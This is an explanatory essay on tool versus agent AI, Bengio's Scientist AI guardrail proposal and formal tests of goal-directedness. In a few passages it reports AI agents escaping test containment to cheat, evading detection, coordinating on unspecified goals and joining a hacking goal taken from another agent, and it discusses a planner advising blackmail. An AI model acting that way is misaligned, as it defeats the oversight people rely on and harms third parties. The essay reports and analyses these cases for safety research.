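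Current systems have taken comparable steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Whatever their motivations, these systems evidently had the knowledge and the available actions to go well beyond their tasks as the designers had pictured them.

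### Should the planner also act?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers keep planning and acting separate. He made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His model of a "tool" was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. An agent and a tool both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains it to the user.

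Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and expected the same of a future AI with general abilities. Such a tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because neither step included an instruction to maximise its influence on the world. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some.

Yudkowsky replied that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess engine's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, so a tool has to select what to tell its user. If it selects by predicting how the user will react, it is again choosing an action for its consequences. If it selects some other way, somebody has to find a rule that reliably leaves the user well informed.

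Yudkowsky took the argument further in a later debate with Richard Ngo, which Astral Codex Ten reviewed. Ngo suggested a system that only makes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that if somebody gives it a description of the real world as the hypothetical, it will output a plan that works in the real world, including any harmful steps the plan needs. He thought the danger came from "the structure of planning" rather than from caring about reality. The moderator expected some readers to object that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, but replied that such a planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous kind of system.

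The dialogue with Wentworth makes the argument without mentioning agents. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Many of the top plans would involve acquiring money, power and other resources, since these help with almost anything. Human values are complicated, so few of the plans would happen to respect them. A researcher could reject the bad plans, but would have to recognise them, and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one.

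Another commenter returned to chess. Suppose somebody asks a powerful planning program how to beat a grandmaster, and it searches for the advice most likely to succeed. It could recommend good moves, but the user might play them badly. It could instead advise the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the user knew about his affair, and lose on purpose. This program has no socket to switch off and only outputs text. It differs from Stockfish because it searches over any advice, and its model includes the grandmaster's private life.

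The weakness of the argument is that it seems to apply to every task. In the comments, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from winning a chess game to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly failed for chess, and he guessed that it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved. He granted, for the sake of argument, that it worked for the galaxy. He asked where in between the danger began, and why curing cancer fell on the dangerous side. Someone answered that it depended on how hard a task was and how isolated it was from the real world. This is a sensible guide and fits the chess example, but it doesn't tell a developer how powerful a planner can safely become. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that work through people and institutions and that the user can't check.

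### The pressure to add the missing parts

Even if tools are safer, people may not be content with them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that users mostly want results rather than advice, much as they would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Having a person approve each step also limits how much a process can speed up. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed.

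Chess players have already gone through this in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, the engine suggested several moves and the human picked one. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

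Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which parts of a problem to spend time on and which external tools to use should learn more than one that passively receives data. An agent can also do anything a tool can by restricting itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent learns when to hold back.

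Language models partly support both sides. They acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting in the world, so a tool can become very capable. But companies then put these models into loops with tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to business sense, since users want agents. So far, Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the claim that a system has to act to become intelligent.

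A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable one, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, just as a route planner that knew about self-driving cars might recommend using one.

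In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability has to take the form of a single agent. He described a future of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could cover more and more tasks without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. In Astral Codex Ten's example, somebody who wants to cure cancer could build a program for that task, just as one builds a program to play chess.

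The blog cited history as encouraging evidence for this view. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players would also be smart enough to give up chess for philosophy, but programs that can beat them have never done so. But the blog also gave a strong reason why services might not be enough: somebody else would build an agent anyway. Companies have since built a mixture of the two. One general model handles millions of separate requests, many as bounded as Drexler's services, but the same model can also work on a long project with broad permissions. Whether it acts as a service or as an agent depends largely on the scaffold and the request.

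### Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's approach is to avoid giving the most intelligent component any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would help researchers and could also act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero says agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It hopes to make its system highly intelligent while restricting its goals and actions.

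Text prediction alone doesn't turn an optimiser into an agent with open-ended goals. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a perfect text predictor that is asked to write down what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our situation. The predictor would need an accurate model of such an agent to answer correctly, and connecting that model to the outside world would produce the agent itself. Bengio worries that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that further training on users' approval rewards the model for its effects on those users.

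*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could avoid both problems. Software would label the training data to separate "X is true" from "this person claimed X on this date". When a person writes "I must not let them shut me down", the system would treat the sentence as evidence about the writer and wouldn't learn to continue in the same voice. The Predictor would then learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. Its target is the probability that Bayes' theorem would give, given all the data.

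The second safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means training never scores a prediction by what happens after somebody uses it. Suppose a program forecasts traffic jams, and drivers avoid the roads it mentions. If its developers scored each forecast by how smoothly traffic then flowed, they would reward forecasts that steer drivers, whether or not those forecasts were accurate. Training on a fixed set of past observations gives no such reward.

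Separate code that people can inspect would handle anything that requires action, such as running a search. A guardrail would also check each answer before release. The Predictor would estimate the probability of harm with and without the answer, and the guardrail would withhold the answer if it raised the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if answering raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

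The main result, from July 2026, is a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain conditions hold. A Predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many separate questions to get serious harm past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours those few. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls the chance "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions.

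The paper lists what the labelling software has to do but doesn't give an algorithm for it, and separating facts from claims in billions of documents is very hard. The proof also requires that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them by accident. Gwern's essay raises the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain its own planning processes, because planning helps it find answers. Consequence invariance removes one reason for such a process to acquire aims about the world, but nobody has yet shown in a large trained system that this is enough to prevent it.

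The proof covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of correct predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. If a user asked what a chess player willing to do anything to win would do next, the Predictor might correctly predict that the player would cut the opponent's power. Whether the power was then actually cut would depend on the user and on the code around the Predictor.

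## Tests for whether a system is pursuing a goal

Someone playing against a chess engine usually assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. This is easier than thinking about its code, and it predicts the engine's moves fairly well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. It means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do what such an agent would do. The *physical stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, works better for a falling stone.

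On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) points out that this description helps us anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. People increasingly take the same stance towards AI. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

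But one could also say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. A usable test has to compare such a description with alternative ones, or find an experiment for which they predict different results.

### Device or agent

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to compare two kinds of description of a system. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws give the exact curve of its fall and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. It plays well even without search, and "it wants to win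 at Go" is much shorter than its device description, which is mostly a huge list of numbers.

If both kinds of description start out equally likely, the rule is:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move by a device depended on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. The agents headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes.

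| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

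The clumsy path to the blue balloon still counts strongly as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple reaction to walls would lead there. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It at first looked more like a device's path, but an agent became by far the better description once the researchers allowed agents to change goals midway. The result therefore depends on which descriptions the observer has thought of. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

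### Changing what an action leads to

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does so perfectly, so a test that looks only at results could mistake it for an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem with the Bayesian method. It also notes that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, no description can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.

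"Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test, because it would stay where it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

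In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that pursues the cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time.

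A further experiment tests whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake or only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter gives out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only for the cheese, it now has no reason to keep adapting to the ice.

Kenton and colleagues used this reasoning to question the conclusion of an earlier safety analysis that a content recommender had no incentive to change a user's opinions. That conclusion relied on the recommender choosing posts to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. But engineers usually build such models from past clicks. If people started responding differently to recommendations, the model would change and so would the recommendations, which means the recommender would be adapting to its own effect on people.

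The test works only if the experimenter can change the consequences of the system's actions and the system can find out about the change. The result also depends on which parts of the situation the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the system's final goal, a means to that goal will look like the goal itself. The method also wrongly treats a person and a robot as one agent when they pursue exactly the same goal.

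A network with fixed weights usually fails this test, because it would behave differently only after retraining. Kenton and colleagues would then count the network and its training process together as the agent. Language models complicate this because they can read a description of the change in their prompt. Højmark and colleagues came close to running this test when they changed o3's beliefs about its grader and found that o3's behaviour changed too.

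### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the intentional stance into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their mouse also starts in the middle of three squares, but without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse knows which. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation has four steps, and all logarithms are natural ones:

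1. Give each outcome a value, or utility. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. Build a model of a mouse that pursues cheese more or less reliably. "Maximum entropy" means that the model mouse is as random as it can be, given how well it does on average. This makes the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is the mouse's "rationality":

   P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

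3. Find the β that predicts the real mouse best. With β = log 2, exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is ½, so the model moves towards the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, like the real mouse.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same figure for random guessing. The model gets 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives every move a probability of ½ and gets log ½ = −0.69.

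The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite. The model then predicts every move with certainty, so its log-probability is log 1 = 0 and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. Doubling the utilities does not change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. Scores can be higher when there are more options to choose from, because the behaviour can then provide more evidence.

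Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, looked for cases where such a definition fails. They removed the cheese, replaced the mouse with a stone, and replaced the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In all three cases, random behaviour does as well as any other, so nobody can distinguish it from the pursuit of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues can answer this objection with their proof that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which covers the missing cheese and the stone. The black hole case also scores zero if both moves have the same utility, because the model then predicts 50–50 whatever β is. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how the problem is set up, and that zero is both the lowest and the highest possible score in such a case. That is a good reason to read the score as a measure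 of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do. A mouse that can't influence the outcome gives no evidence about what it wants, so a zero doesn't show that it wants nothing.

### The thermostat and the route planner

The three tests give different results for the thermostat. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

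The thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

The thermostat does best on MacDermott and colleagues' score. Each reading can be treated as a separate choice between heating and not heating, worth +1 if it moves the room's temperature towards the setting and −1 if it moves it away. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 0.69 per reading, the same as the perfect mouse. If somebody disconnects the heater, the score drops to zero.

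A planner might always find the shortest of the 12 tours of the five towns, whatever driving times it receives. A lookup table describing it as a device would need an entry for every possible set of driving times, so "it wants the shortest tour" is a much shorter description. But if the list of possible devices also includes "calculate all 12 tours and print the shortest", that description is about as short as the goal, and the agent description loses most of its advantage. Orseau and colleagues discuss a general form of this problem. If devices can be any computer program, one of them can contain a general planning routine, which limits how much better an agent description can be. They suggest giving slow programs a lower prior probability.

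The planner passes Kenton and colleagues' test only for changes that can be entered as input. If roadworks slow a road down and somebody enters the new time, the planner may print a different tour. If the driver instead starts swapping the second and third stops on every list, a human dispatcher who knew this would write the list so that the swap produced the intended order. The planner has no input for the driver's habits, so it would print the same list as before.

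The planner's score on the third test is the highest possible. A random guess gives each tour a probability of 1/12, so perfect prediction scores log 12, or about 2.48 nats. This equals the 3.6 bits that Yudkowsky's formula gave for the same tour. The score applies only to the length of the printed tour. If nobody reads the list, the planner scores zero for getting parcels delivered.

A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the supposed goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness can get the top score for aiming at its own outputs, so they see little use in scoring a language model on the text it writes. Scores for outcomes further from the system are more informative. We cannot tell from the planner's perfect score for tour length whether it would do anything to get the parcels delivered.

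### One path, many goals

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or something to eat. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system has.

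MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent on a grid of 4 × 10 squares, where it had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while gusts of wind pushed it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and the agent behaved optimally each time. Its goal-directedness score for the enlarged goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When a program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than its actual goal did.

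Kenton and colleagues' approach can settle particular cases. An experimenter who replaces the cheese with bread will find out whether the mouse wants only cheese. But each experiment rules out only some descriptions and leaves many others. We don't always need to choose between these to predict what a system will do, because two goals that lead to the same actions in every situation we care about predict those actions equally well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about beliefs and goals together, and adds that there may be no fact about which of several similar descriptions a system really fits. The choice becomes important when the descriptions predict different actions, as when an agent from mazes with red doors meets a blue door.

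Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues would probably not object, since the probability they calculate explicitly depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

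Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away from it might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI systems already influence each other's goals. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website of the company Hugging Face. They got this goal from another AI agent, and no human had supplied it.

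### Having an ability and using it

A mouse with a blocked nose may want cheese as much as any other and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses for the task it receives:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result)

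The attainable result is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model achieved this result, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Towers made from two random blocks average 15 cm, and towers made from the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the model can measure the blocks well enough to average 17.2 cm but actually averages 16.6 cm, it scores (16.6 − 15) / (17.2 − 15), or about 0.73.

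The difficult part is finding the attainable result. Everitt and colleagues first gave the models each part of a task separately. For the tower, they asked for the height of a single block and recorded the errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They used four main tasks:

- *Information gathering:* build the tallest two-block tower using noisy measurements.
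- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute:* also build those towers, while the environment replaces 20% of the actions with random ones and sometimes inserts passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.
- *Combined:* do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

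The models often lost points by taking too few measurements. A single reading was typically off by about 10% of the block's height, while the average of nine readings would be off by about 3%. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but didn't close the gap.

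There were other gaps between the models' abilities and their use of them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

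The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one, and that it understands how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always took the right approach, though on three of the tasks they first needed a hint that their first guess might not be the best. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model pursuing that goal will take fewer measurements. The tested models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

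The formula also works poorly for very simple systems. A working thermostat scores 1 because it uses its full capability. For the black hole, the attainable and random results are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

### How far observation can go

In all the tests so far, we use a system's behaviour to infer something we can't observe directly. This is fairly easy with a dog. We can assume that it wants food, so if it goes to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that many combinations of the two may then explain the same actions.

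*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) found that neural networks shown only agents' behaviour identified the agents' motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but their belief systems with at most 34%. The result for motivations may not extend to unfamiliar systems, because the networks had to recognise kinds of motivation that the researchers had already defined, and no such list is available for an unfamiliar system.

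Bellot and colleagues showed that even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what a system will do in new conditions. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It knows exactly how each works in ordinary patients, and the observer has seen all the results, including the patients' blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. At least two world models fit everything the observer has seen:

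| | Ordinary patients who benefit | With the second drug, by world model 1 | With the second drug, by world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Treatment B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first world model will choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second will choose A. Both have the goal of helping the patients recover, and until now they have behaved identically.

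In other cases the observer can rule out some decisions in advance. Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly when this can be done, which is more often if the new condition was already common in the observed data. An observer who knows only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. The observer can predict less if the system pursues something merely correlated with recovery, and can predict nothing from past behaviour if the relationship between the two is completely unknown.

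These limits apply even to a system that has an accurate picture of its training environment and always chooses what it expects to work best, so they are a real problem for any test that relies only on observing behaviour. Kenton and colleagues can partly avoid them by experimenting, since each new environment narrows down the possible world models. The method of Richens and colleagues takes this further by offering an agent many different goals to recover its world model. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Both they and Bellot's team see promise in looking inside the system.

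### Looking for goals inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for traces that pursuing a reward leaves in a policy. They compared two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose it at random. The other is to choose a random reward function and then a policy that does almost as well as possible on it. Their measure is a ratio:

goal-directedness = P(policy | near-optimal for a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

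A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, given in only a few situations, so a good policy has to look further ahead. Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate them. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that pursued a reward stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach.

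To test language models by analogy, researchers trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token, while others, standing in for more goal-directed systems, learned from one random token per text. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the two groups apart, even when they had trained on different problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between them. This is decent evidence that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace in the activations. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model that learns from one token isn't obviously pursuing a goal more than a model that learns from all of them.

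Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. Different networks, or different parts of the same network, can pursue the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow, and a probe that found "yellow" in its brain wouldn't reveal that it was after cheese. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers given the networks' weights identified which task a network had learned no better than chance.

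The experiment is a weak argument against probes in general. Its networks only sorted points into two groups, which is hardly a goal, and its classifiers read the networks' fixed weights. Other probes found the plans of Sokoban agents by reading their activity during a task. The yellow cheese example is a better argument because it shows that a researcher also has to know how the internal representation relates to the world.

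Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it moved through mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal square. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. Its moves got worse in larger mazes and mazes with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

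In one kind of maze, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

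Removing the door is a small version of Kenton and colleagues' test, since it changes what fetching the key leads to. The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key to reach the goal. The remaining 17% doesn't fit that explanation. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

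The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed map was blurry, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers could then check whether a bad move made sense given the model's own map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map.

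This suggests that many failures occurred because the model had a poor map, not because it lacked a goal, which a purely behavioural test would have missed. The figure probably overstates the effect, however, because the model has only four possible moves, so some of the matches must be coincidences.

Other probes looked for plans. They predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The map became harder to read after reasoning, as if the model had replaced a rough overview with a decision about the next step.

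It is less certain that the model uses this map to choose its moves. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, had no effect.

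## What superhuman results show about general ability

A superhuman score on one task is evidence about other tasks only if whatever produced it also works on them. A route planner's methods also work for planning the order in which to drill holes in a circuit board, but not for writing a letter. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about how far any search method can generalise.

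### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem covers search procedures that get information about an objective function only by evaluating it at chosen inputs, and that never evaluate the same input twice. On a finite search space, all such procedures perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C, and a search procedure has two tries to find an input with the value 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. One procedure tries A and then B, while another tries C and then B.

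| Values at A, B, C | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | finds a 1 | fails |
| 1, 0, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |

Both procedures succeed on six of the eight functions, and no other procedure can do better or worse. Whichever input a procedure tries first has the value 1 in four of the functions, and whichever it tries second has the value 1 in two of the remaining four.

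The tie extends to other ways of keeping score. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem in terms of the sequence of values that a procedure obtains. After two tries the sequence is 00, 01, 10 or 11, and for every procedure each of these comes from exactly two of the eight functions. All procedures therefore tie on any score that depends only on the sequence, so hill climbing does no better, averaged over all functions, than a program that moves downhill.

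The obvious objection is that nobody has to solve all possible problems. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that the enormous set of all functions contains many "unnatural" ones that would never come up in practice. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for all search algorithms to tie on average when every function in some smaller set is equally likely. The set has to be *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs always produces a function in the set.

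Suppose we know that the values never fall from A to B to C. This leaves four functions: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Shuffling 001 can give 100, which isn't on the list, so the theorem no longer guarantees a tie. A procedure that starts at C now finds a 1 on its first try for three of the four functions, and a procedure that starts at A does so for only one.

Sets that force a tie are rare. The eight functions form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of these are closed under permutation, because such a set must contain all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. With ten inputs, the share falls to about 1 in 10³⁰⁵. Igel and Toussaint also think the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. Delivery rounds don't meet it, since two tours that differ by one swap share most of their roads and so tend to have similar lengths. Local search relies on this pattern,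 and shuffling the lengths among the tours would destroy it.

Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that anyone who designs a search algorithm implicitly assumes that some objective functions are more likely than others. It also gives a version of the theorem that compares algorithms over all such assumptions, and again an algorithm that does better under some of them does worse under the rest. Even if real problems are unevenly distributed, an algorithm can therefore exploit this only if its assumptions, whether from its designer or its training data, are roughly right.

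The no-free-lunch theorem is a much weaker limit than its name suggests. A search procedure beats blind guessing because its assumptions fit the problems it meets, but one set of assumptions might fit nearly every problem that people care about. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that work from a description of the problem, as Concorde did when it used rules that every tour obeys to prove the Korean walk optimal. So the theorem doesn't rule out general ability, but it does mean that a high score on one task can't by itself show how many other problems a procedure's assumptions fit.

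### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Go is the best-known example of a game in which programs overtook people sooner than expected. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capturing enemy groups by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A 2018 column in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine described AlphaGo's play as unbeatable, but denied that the program reasoned like a person.

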